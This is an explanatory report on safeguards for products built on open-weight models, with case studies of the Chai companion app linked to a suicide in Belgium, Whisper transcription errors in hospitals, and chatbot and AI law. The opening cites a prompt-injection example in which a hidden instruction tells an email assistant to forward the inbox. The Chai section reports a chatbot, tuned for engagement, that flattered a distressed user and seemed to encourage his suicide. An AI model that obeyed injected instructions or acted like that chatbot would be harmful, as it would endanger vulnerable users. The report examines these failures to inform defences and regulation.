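If the model can act through tools, the integrator has to decide what each tool may do. In the earlier example, an email assistant receives a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. A detector such as Prompt Guard might miss the instruction, and the model might obey it, but the attack still fails if the assistant can only read and draft messages, not send them. Such permissions work because ordinary code enforces them outside the model. Integrators can also restrict each session to one customer's records and ask a person to confirm payments or deletions. These limits remove some of the convenience customers are paying for, and people who see too many confirmation requests tend to approve them without reading.

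Age limits are meant to keep children away from products designed for adults. Asking for a date of birth is easy but stops few determined children. Checking an identity document works better but makes the company hold more sensitive data. Rate limits cap the number of messages an account may send, which slows repeated attacks. However, people can open new accounts, and a low cap can cut off a worried customer mid-conversation.

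### Logging, human review and incident response

A log should record the question, the answer, the passages that the search returned, the filter's decision and the versions of the model and the filter. Without these records, the company may be unable to work out why an answer was wrong or who else received it. Monitoring means looking through the log for patterns such as a sudden rise in blocked messages. Partnership on AI notes that application developers can see more of what users do than model developers can, but that monitoring takes continuing resources and can intrude on privacy. Privacy matters a great deal for health questions. A fluent wrong answer looks like a right one in a log, so monitoring finds factual errors only if somebody checks the facts.

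People can review answers before the user sees them, or review a sample afterwards. In the worked example, the filter blocks 1,168 messages a day, of which only 170 are harmful. At two minutes each, checking all the blocked messages would take 39 hours a day. Reading all 100,000 messages would take more than 3,000 hours. Most companies can therefore review only a small class of risky answers in advance. Reviewers also need the right knowledge and the source in front of them, or they will approve mistakes that sound plausible.

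To respond to incidents, the company needs a channel through which users and outsiders can report harm, a person with authority to switch off a feature, and a way to reach other users who may have received the same answer. Partnership on AI adds that staff should be able to report problems safely and that companies could contribute anonymised cases to the public AI Incident Database. With open weights, a corrected model helps only the integrators that install it, so someone has to watch for the developer's announcements and decide whether to upgrade.

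### Testing before release and after each update

The integrator should test the whole product with its filters, documents and tools in place, since published scores usually describe the model alone. The test should include harmful requests, ordinary requests from the intended customers, and questions whose answers the integrator already knows, in every language the product is offered in. Setting the pass mark beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

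The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises model developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training, architecture, tools or release method. The same rule would suit integrators if it also covered changes to the system prompt, the guard model and the approved documents. A small edit to the prompt may alter thousands of answers. Repeated testing takes time and delays improvements, and a product that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the testers didn't think of.

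### How the safeguards fit voluntary guidance

Two sets of voluntary guidance cover much of this subject. Partnership on AI lists 15 strategies under the headings prevent, detect and respond, and says who should carry out each one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mainly addresses developers.

| Safeguard | Partnership on AI | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* |
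|---|---|---|
| Filters, guard models and scope limits | Prevent: integrators add filters and output limits suited to their own use | Guard models give integrators a starting point |
| Testing | Prevent: integrators support the developer's tests and keep evaluating their product | Developers test again after material changes |
| Logging and monitoring | Detect: integrators watch use closely and act on reports | Monitoring shifts to download platforms and companies running the model |
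| Account limits | Respond: warnings, suspensions and, in severe cases, reports to the authorities | Customer identity checks shift to the same parties |
| Incident response | Detect and respond: reporting channels and a plan for misuse | Shared warning and response arrangements |
| Approved sources, tool permissions, human review | No separate strategy | New tool abilities call for new tests |

The last row shows a serious gap for products like the medicine app. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse, but most of its examples concern harmful content or people who misuse a product. A company could adopt every strategy in the Partnership on AI column and still give a careful customer a false answer. The guidance also sets no required catch rate or error rate, so a company that follows it has considered the right subjects, but its safeguards may not work.

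Partnership on AI also argues that an open base model probably adds little to the risk of toxicity, bias or misuse in the finished application, and that application-level safety features are necessary whether or not the model is open. The claim about risk seems right when an integrator rebuilds the missing protections, but is less convincing when a company downloads the weights and adds only a system prompt.

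### Safeguards for the medicine-advice app

The company behind the invented app might begin with a refusal filter, since guard models are free and easy to install. But the filter would not have protected the injured user, who asked an ordinary question about taking two drugs together. The input filter detects no harmful intent and passes the question to the model, which produces a made-up answer. The output guard checks only for forbidden content, so it lets through a polite paragraph about medicines. In the worked example, this exchange would be among the 98,802 harmless messages that the filter is supposed to pass. A stricter filter would block more customers without making the remaining answers more accurate.

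Guard models do poorly even when the falsehood is obvious. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, marked only 6% of English misinformation prompts as unsafe, and none of the Igbo ones. The best version of Llama Guard did significantly better, but it would still need pharmacological information to recognise an invented drug interaction.

The company should first limit what its product does, because the model's developer advises against medical use. The safest product would explain approved leaflets and look up known drug interactions, but leave diagnosis and personal doses to professionals.

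Ordinary code, not the model, should check for drug interactions. The user picks both medicines from a list, which avoids confusion between similar names, and the code looks up the pair in a database that pharmacists maintain. If the pair has an entry, the app displays the approved wording from it. The model may help the user find the right medicine or explain a term, but it does not write the warning. If there is no entry, the app displays a message that it has no information and refers the user to a pharmacist. It must never treat a missing entry as evidence that the combination is safe.

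A refusal filter is still useful, because some people will ask about overdoses or try to obtain controlled drugs. If a question suggests self-harm, the app should direct the user to crisis help rather than just refuse. The app doesn't need access to email, payments or the open web, and it should hide the model's written reasoning from users. It should also log which database version each user saw, so that if an entry proves wrong, the company can warn the users who may have seen it.

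Before launch, pharmacists should test the app in every language it is sold in, using pairs of medicines known to be dangerous together, harmless pairs, misspelt names and medicines missing from the database. They should repeat the tests after every change to the model or the data, and review a sample of real conversations each week. If they keep finding dangerous errors, the company should remove the interaction feature.

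## Chai: a companion app built on GPT-J and a death in Belgium

Chai is an app on which people chat with artificial characters for company or entertainment. Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, built these chatbots on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, an interview with the widow of a man who had died by suicide after talking with one of the chatbots for six weeks. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from that interview.

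### What the reporting established

La Libre called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. Over about two years he had become intensely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. He then began chatting with Eliza, which Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) identifies as the app's default character. After his death his family found the conversations on his phone and computer, and La Libre read them.

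The chatbot's replies agreed with almost everything Pierre wrote. Some expressed attachment to him, and one said that his wife and children were dead. Pierre eventually offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet. The chatbot seemed to encourage the idea, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), and La Libre found that it did nothing to stop him.

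Claire is convinced that her husband, Pierre, would still be alive without the chatbot, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist who saw him occasionally felt the same. But Pierre had gone through a difficult period a year earlier, long before he found the app. Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

Other journalists could not establish what part the chatbot played. Verheyden (2023) explains in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that the Flemish broadcaster VRT knew of the case weeks before La Libre's report. VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had a history of mental illness, had been psychotic or was taking medication. The intermediary rejected the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview. La Libre published only a small part of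 the six weeks of messages. The published messages show the chatbot failing a man in danger, but nobody can tell from them whether he would have lived without it.

### GPT-J and its model card

EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 under the Apache licence. The model has six billion parameters and was only pretrained, so it continues whatever text it receives and has not learned to refuse. The current model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, describes it as "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and says it "cannot be used for human-facing interactions".

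EleutherAI probably wrote this warning after Pierre's death, so Chai probably had no chance to follow it before then. The card's edit history (EleutherAI, *gpt-j-6b*, 2021) shows that someone "updated the use section" on 29 March 2023, the day after La Libre's report. The August 2021 wording, preserved in Hallahan's *Update README.md*, has a section on intended use but no warning against deployment or human-facing use. It does caution that offensive content may appear without warning, and it recommends "having a human curate or filter the outputs before releasing them".

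Chai launched its platform in May 2022, so it could have read the earlier warning. It could hardly have followed the advice literally, since nobody can check every reply in a live chat before the user sees it. The company needed automatic filters or a safer model.

The later wording is also weaker than it looks, because "and/or" allows a company that has fine-tuned the model for any purpose to claim it has met the condition. Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J, but mainly to make it more entertaining. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Few integrators have accepted so plainly that a product's behaviour came from their changes rather than the base model.

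### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Chai's researchers described this work in the same month as La Libre's report, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They start from the view that a social chatbot should above all be engaging. They first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.

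They then trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would hold a user's interest. It learned from the behaviour of Chai's users, so nobody had to rate replies by hand. Depending on the version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting after it or if the user did not press the button for a different reply. When someone sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest.

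Chai tested the system on its customers by randomly assigning them a chatbot with or without the reward model and comparing the length of their conversations over about twelve hours. The best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%. For the more promising versions, Chai also split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and recorded how many were still using the app 30 days later. One 30-day experiment compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none.

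| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 users in a group would otherwise have stayed, about 130 stayed with the best reward model.

Irvine and colleagues judged the chatbots by conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention. None of these measures distinguishes a user who enjoys the app from one who depends on it. Claire said Pierre turned to Eliza morning and evening and could no longer do without it. On these measures, he would have looked like a satisfied user. The reporting does not establish whether the version he used had a reward model.

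In the same experiments, adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A safety filter that held back each reply while checking the text would therefore have reduced the engagement Chai was trying to increase.

### How Chai measured safety

In April 2023 Chai published *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues), a study of moderation. The researchers gave each group of new users one of five versions of the chatbot. An automatic classifier scored 10,000 replies from each version for safety, and Chai counted how many users returned after 30 days.

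| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J fine-tuned on literature | 50.5% | baseline |
| Trained further on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a moderation filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that moderation doesn't have to spoil users' enjoyment and can even increase it. In the last two rows, adding a filter improved both safety and retention, which supports this conclusion. But the least safe version kept more users than the safest one, and a company that chose among the unfiltered versions by retention alone would have picked the least safe. The researchers accept that training on users' suggestions may have mattered more than safety did.

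The safety scores were also a poor measure of the danger Pierre faced. The training data filter covered hate, sexual content and violence, but the paper does not list self-harm among the filter's categories. The classifier that produced the scores checked for toxic language. A warm, polite reply that supported a suicidal user's plan could pass both the filter and the classifier.

Chai set out its wider approach in June 2023, in Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*. The framework has three parts:

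- *Content safeguarding.* Users can create their own characters. Before a character goes live, Chai feeds it thousands of logged conversations, runs a safety classifier on its replies and discards it if they seem unsafe.
- *Stability and robustness.* Chai often retrains the base model on recent conversations so that it can cope with new kinds of message.
- *Operational transparency and traceability.* Chai stores every conversation, examines replies that users report and reviews others periodically.

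The logs could have been the most useful of these safeguards for someone like Pierre, because his decline showed across weeks of messages. However, the framework describes no system for spotting a user in growing distress, and a user who trusts a character is unlikely to report it.

To show that the framework worked, Lu and colleagues measured the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared in a dictionary of terms about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after major updates, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. This is weak evidence because Chai's users typically held two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, and one person's crisis would barely change a share calculated over a billion words. A reply that mentioned suicide in order to offer help could even raise the share. Lu and colleagues mention neither Pierre's death nor the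 crisis message that Chai had introduced by then.

### The crisis message, and what journalists found

Before Chai changed the app, De Standaard's reporters created a character and wrote to it as if they were depressed. The character sometimes tried to cheer them up, but then encouraged suicide. The app never suggested a helpline, though most social networks did. The reporters sent a screenshot to Rialan, who replied that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that Chai's very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later Rialan sent them a screenshot of a new warning that directed users to a support organisation.

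William Beauchamp, another co-founder, told Vice that the company had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. When a user mentioned something potentially unsafe, the app would now display helpful text under the chatbot's reply. Vice's reporters tested the updated app and still got seriously harmful content about suicide when they asked for it directly.

Journalists' tests showed that Chai's first fix changed what appeared beside the reply but did not reliably stop the reply itself. There were too few tests to show how often the app failed. Checking the chatbot's answers, as described earlier for gpt-oss, would have addressed the failure to stop these replies, though existing guard models miss many harmful answers.

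### California's law on companion chatbots

Chai added its warning voluntarily, but California has since required a similar safeguard. SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

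| Subject | What the operator must do | Relevance to a case like Pierre's |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled; warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Small: Pierre knew Eliza was a chatbot |
| Self-harm | Keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details | Direct |
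| Minors | If it knows a user is a minor, disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | None: Pierre was an adult |
| Reporting | From July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals | Indirect: regulators would see how often users were in crisis |
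| Right to sue | Face claims from anyone injured by a violation, for a court order, legal costs and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Direct, if the violation caused the injury |

All these duties fall on the "operator", which the law defines as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. An app company in Chai's position would owe every duty in the table even if someone else trained its model. EleutherAI would owe none of them for publishing GPT-J's weights.

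The self-harm rule requires operators to have a protocol for preventing harmful content, and a crisis referral is only one required part of it. An app that displayed a helpline under a reply encouraging suicide would have a weak case that it complied. The law does not specify how effective the protocol must be, so a court may have to decide whether an operator with a sensible protocol is liable when the protocol fails.

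Anyone who sues must also show that the injury resulted from the violation, and the reporting on Pierre leaves that uncertain. The law does not rule out other claims, including product claims like those in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American lawsuit over another companion app.

### New York and the laws that followed

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws of this kind. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require providers to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. New York's current law has no stricter rules for minors.

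That will change on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that a law signed in October 2026 bans twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors and requires age checks. The categories extend well beyond self-harm content, and Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, lists simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before. The bill's sponsor objected to chatbots that feign sadness when a child tries to leave.

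In September 2026 California went further for children by enacting Adam's Law, which commemorates Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. From July 2027 it replaces SB 243's rules for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, undergo independent audits and switch off long-term conversational memory by default. If a child seems to be in imminent danger, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

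The invented medicine-advice app probably falls outside SB 243 if it answers only questions about medicines and does not remember its users. Tobey and colleagues note that five of the 2027 laws, including Colorado's, use a broader definition that covers any bot simulating human conversation, with exceptions for narrow functions. Colorado's law also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as health care providers, so the company should avoid a system prompt that tells the model to play a pharmacist.

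### Why a crisis message may not be enough

A crisis message is easy to add, and it may reach someone who is ready to accept help. The objection is that it interrupts the conversation only briefly, while the rest of the product is designed to prolong it. On an app like Chai, the message could appear below a reply that the software selected because it was likely to keep the user chatting.

The message also appears only if the user mentions self-harm in terms the software recognises. Pierre's conversations began with overpopulation and economic growth and only later turned to religion and sacrifice. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect delusional language, warns that replies that each look harmless can reinforce a harmful belief over many turns. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block. The study also found that giving the chatbot a score for delusional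 language in the user's latest message could slow or reverse the escalation. An integrator could use such a score to stop ranking replies by engagement when a user appears to be in trouble.

SB 243 does not require anything of that kind. An automated summary in BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) suggests that an earlier draft would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, but the enacted law has no such rule. Oregon's law comes closer, because from 2027 it requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what further help the chatbot gives a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

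In Chai's own results, its moderation filter improved both safety and engagement, which is a reason not to treat the two as simple opposites. But the results also give a company a commercial reason to stop at the level of safety that keeps the most users, which may be too low for the few users most at risk. Most of the new rules on manipulative or addictive design protect only minors. For adults like Pierre, the state laws mainly require a notice that the chatbot is artificial and a protocol for responding when they mention suicide.

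## Whisper: a transcription model used in hospitals against its own documentation

Chai's users read the chatbot's replies themselves, but a patient may never see the text that a doctor's AI transcription tool produces, even though it can enter the medical record and affect later treatment. Some of these tools build on Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released with open weights in September 2022. Whisper covers 99 languages, and its licence allows commercial use. Although newer models are more accurate in some languages, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

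### The warnings in the model card

In its model card for Whisper, OpenAI warns that transcripts may include text "not actually spoken in the audio input". It recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could seriously affect the outcome. It also strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

The card does not mention medicine, but the next doctor may choose a treatment based on the note, so a vendor could argue only weakly that its tool just takes notes while the doctor makes the decisions. The card's recommendation is not binding, however. OpenAI's policy for its paid service prohibits certain high-stakes uses, according to techyes' *Open ai whisper hospitals transcription hallucinations studies* (2024), a copy of an article from The Verge. A company that downloads the weights gets only the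 recommendation, with no figure for how often Whisper invents text, so it has to measure that itself.

### How a speech model writes words nobody spoke

Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and its decoder uses them to write the transcript piece by piece. The decoder chooses each piece based on the sound and the words it has already written. Those earlier words help with an unclear one by narrowing the possibilities. But when nobody is speaking, the sound gives the decoder almost no guidance, and it may write whatever text seems likely to come next. To leave a silence blank, the decoder has to stop writing, which Zolkepli describes as the thing it does worst.

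The invented text often resembles captions from online videos, probably because Whisper was trained on many of them. In one recording, a speaker retelling Cinderella trailed off mid-sentence, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the fault. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips that made a model invent or endlessly repeat text. In AudioSet, which contains unedited sound from YouTube, 54.7% of clips did so, compared with 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but includes only the segments with speech. Medical visits have pauses while the doctor examines the patient or types, so a company that tests only on recordings with the pauses cut out will underestimate the problem.

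### The *Careless Whisper* study

The best-known measurement comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024), for which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's hosted version of the model in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, who talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group.

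The researchers transcribed each recording twice, because the text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than a human transcript. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

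Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some described violence, some made up names, relationships or health conditions, and some imitated a broadcaster or directed the reader to a website. The researchers based this judgement on the text and did not look for people who had suffered harm.

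The 1.4% rate applies to recordings that lasted about ten seconds on average, so the rate for a whole consultation can be much higher. A ten-minute consultation contains 60 stretches of that length. If each independently had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, 57% of consultations would have invented text in at least one stretch. This is a rough estimate for the Whisper of early 2023 without added safeguards.

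Whisper had improved by December 2023, when the researchers repeated the test and only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. They found no comparable problem in services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, but the comparison favoured those services because the researchers had selected the recordings on which Whisper failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit by the same team, avoided this bias and again found invented text only in Whisper. It confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. Although the audit appeared in June 2026, its transcripts date from October 2023, so it also describes an older generation of systems.

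### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A more recent clinical test found a much higher rate of invented text. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared ten transcription systems on 200 orthodontic records read aloud. Whisper large-v2, an older version, invented text in 57 of the 200 records. GPT-4o Transcribe, a newer model that OpenAI offers as a hosted service, invented none. Some of the text Whisper invented was easy to spot, such as a request to subscribe to a channel, but some concerned fillings or missing teeth and could pass for part of the record.

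Every system also made plausible-looking transcription errors that changed the clinical meaning, such as writing "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". The share of records with such an error ranged from 2% for the best system in quiet conditions to 66% for the worst with background noise. A product may make these errors even if it never invents a sentence. The speakers were reading from prepared text, so results could differ in real consultations.

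Replacing Whisper with another model may not fix the problem either. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer speech models from other developers on clips for which the correct transcript was empty. Qwen3-ASR and two other models each produced text for at least 25% of these clips.

### Nabla and the Associated Press investigation

On 26 October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not independent. Engineers interviewed for the investigation reported much higher rates of invention. One found inventions in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These were personal accounts with no common method or recording length, so they are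 weak evidence of how often a medical product fails.

The investigation's main medical example was Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Its tool, built on Whisper, transcribed and summarised conversations between patients and clinicians. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using it, and Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

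Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so a clinician who doubted a sentence in the note could check it against the transcript or their memory, but not against the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but said this could change.

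Nabla (2024) defended its product in a post two days later. It said it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, starting from Whisper and training it on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. A second AI system splits each draft note into facts and checks them against the transcript and information about the patient. The company also let clinicians store the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. It argued that keeping every recording by default would create more privacy and ethical problems than it solved.

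The retraining addresses the fault directly. The fact check is a less convincing remedy because it compares the note with the transcript. If the speech model has invented a drug, the drug is in the transcript, so the check may well pass it as accurate. The check is better suited to catching errors that the summary adds.

In another post on 30 October, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had invented nothing on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text in *Careless Whisper*. Human reviewers had checked the output three times. This is good evidence that Nabla had fixed those failures, but an OpenAI update had already fixed 175 of them by December 2023. The test could not show whether Nabla's model invented text in other recordings, and it did not use real consultations. Nabla had not yet published the code but promised to do so. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter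 for health organisations, reasonably cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product shared all of Whisper's faults, since companies can train such models further.

Burke and Schellmann reported no patient injured by an invented passage. They noted that the effects on patients are hard to know because medical visits are confidential. Nabla said that, over nine million visits, users had sometimes reported transcription errors but had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. But users can report only the inventions they notice, and without a recording, an injured patient would find it difficult to prove that the tool had made something up.

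### Measures that reduce the error

An integrator can retrain the model, as Nabla did. Researchers have also tried steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. The results below are for Whisper large-v3 on sound without speech.

| Method | Test | Clips with invented text before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli's retraining | Silence (42 clips) | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Zolkepli's retraining | Real recordings without a voice | 99.9% | 47.8% |
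| Steering | Non-speech sounds | 86.9% | 27.3% |

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports the steering result. The starting rates differ because the sounds differ, so the table cannot show which method is best. Zolkepli's results are excellent on artificial silence but mediocre on real recordings, which are closer to what a clinic would produce.

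Retraining can also make a model miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, which its developers had trained on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases spoken in the test audio, compared with 69.8% for ordinary large-v3. In a clinic, such a model could omit a patient's mention of an allergy. Zolkepli avoided this trade-off by also training on computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the model would learn to write them only when they were spoken. The retrained model recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

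Retraining Whisper on a hospital's own speech can greatly reduce its errors. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper to the speech of nurses in Taiwan who mix Mandarin and English, and its error rate fell from 44.8% to 6.7%. GPT-4o then turned the transcripts into notes. About 2.5% of the notes' content was not supported by a human transcript of the same speech, but GPT-4o also did this check, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

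Silence detection uses a separate program to remove stretches without speech before Whisper receives the recording, leaving the model unchanged. *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls*, a study of Parkinson's disease, cut out silences longer than five seconds and deleted phrases that Whisper had repeated at least four times in a row. Such filters are easy to add, but they don't catch everything. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* used silence detection and still found that Whisper occasionally detected speech in background chatter. Filtering transcripts against a list of common hallucinations, like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), can remove "thank you for watching" but not a plausible sentence about a dental filling.

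### Measures that let someone catch the error

None of these methods removes all invented text, and the recording is the most useful safeguard for finding the rest. Whisper can timestamp each sentence or word, so an integrator can let the clinician click on a sentence and hear the matching few seconds. For an invented sentence, the clinician would often hear silence or background noise. If the product also writes a summary, it has to link each summary statement to the transcript as well.

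Nabla's concern about privacy is serious, because recordings of medical visits are highly sensitive and a thief could do more damage with them than with a short note. Instead of erasing the audio immediately or keeping it for years, a company could keep each recording until the clinician has signed the note and for a short period afterwards, in case the patient or another doctor questions the note.

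Vendors rely most on clinician sign-off as a safeguard. Nabla points out that clinicians review and approve notes soon after visits they conducted themselves. They would probably notice an invented operation, but a wrong dose, a symptom recorded on the wrong side of the body or a missing remark is harder to spot, especially after a dozen other patients.

O'Kane and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and expect it to be worse when the text reads smoothly. Their reviewers had the correct text in front of them and still needed vigilance to detect errors such as naming the wrong side of the mouth. Clinicians have only their memory to check against, and they use these products to save time.

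None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch before they sign. Su and colleagues required nurses to check every note but tested the drafts, not the nurses' corrections. Sign-off is worth having, but a company shouldn't rely on it until it has tested how many errors clinicians catch. It could plant errors in practice notes and count how many the clinicians correct. Nabla's monitoring relies partly on clinicians' edits, which cannot reveal the errors they overlook.

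### Medical-device rules

Device regulators could in principle demand such tests, but US and EU law both start from the manufacturer's intended use for the software. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for a clinic's administration and, under certain conditions, electronic patient records that do not analyse the data for diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only drafts a note is probably exempt on this basis, although Congress wrote the exemption before software could write the record itself.

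If the tool also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, it needs a different exemption. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for the suggestion. That is difficult if the suggestion is based on a transcript and the recording no longer exists. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so the invented medicine-advice app, which advises consumers, could not use it.

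The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Hospital use alone does not make general-purpose software a medical device, so the regulation normally does not cover plain dictation software. It probably does cover a tool that analyses a conversation with a patient to suggest a diagnosis. Such a tool would usually need an assessment by an independent body before sale, and that requirement can also make it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

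Software that summarises a visit is harder to classify. It determines which facts the next doctor will read, but the vendor can present it as a documentation aid. Two products with the same speech model and error rate may therefore face very different scrutiny because one also offers suggestions.

### What hospitals owe

A hospital that buys a transcription tool is the tool's deployer and remains responsible for its patients' records, whether or not the tool is a medical device. In the EU, data protection law requires the hospital to keep personal data accurate and to have a contract with any vendor that processes the data on its behalf. The same law forbids keeping data longer than necessary, which limits how long a hospital may store recordings but does not require it to erase them immediately. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA also requires a contract with the vendor and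 lets patients ask for corrections to their records. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for transcription.

Hospitals control some of the safeguards too. Nabla's product let clinicians store audio only if their employer's policy allowed it, so a hospital that forbade it removed the best means of checking a disputed note. Hospitals also decide how much time clinicians have to review their notes.

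A hospital that treats stroke patients should test Whisper on speech like theirs before using it for their notes. Whisper's higher error rate for people with aphasia has been public since 2024. Koenecke and colleagues warn that using a biased transcription tool in hiring may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which also applies to hospitals.

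## The EU AI Act: which duties fall on the company that builds the application

EU device law covers a transcription tool only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The EU AI Act of 2024 covers all kinds of AI products, but most of its duties apply only to uses that the EU considers high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules and changing what suppliers must tell the companies that build on their work.

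### Systems, models and their providers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained core, such as gpt-oss, and a system is the product built around it, with its interface, instructions and filters. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. An integrator becomes a provider when it launches its product, even though someone else trained the model. An American integrator that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one. Someone who uses an app privately is neither a provider nor a deployer.

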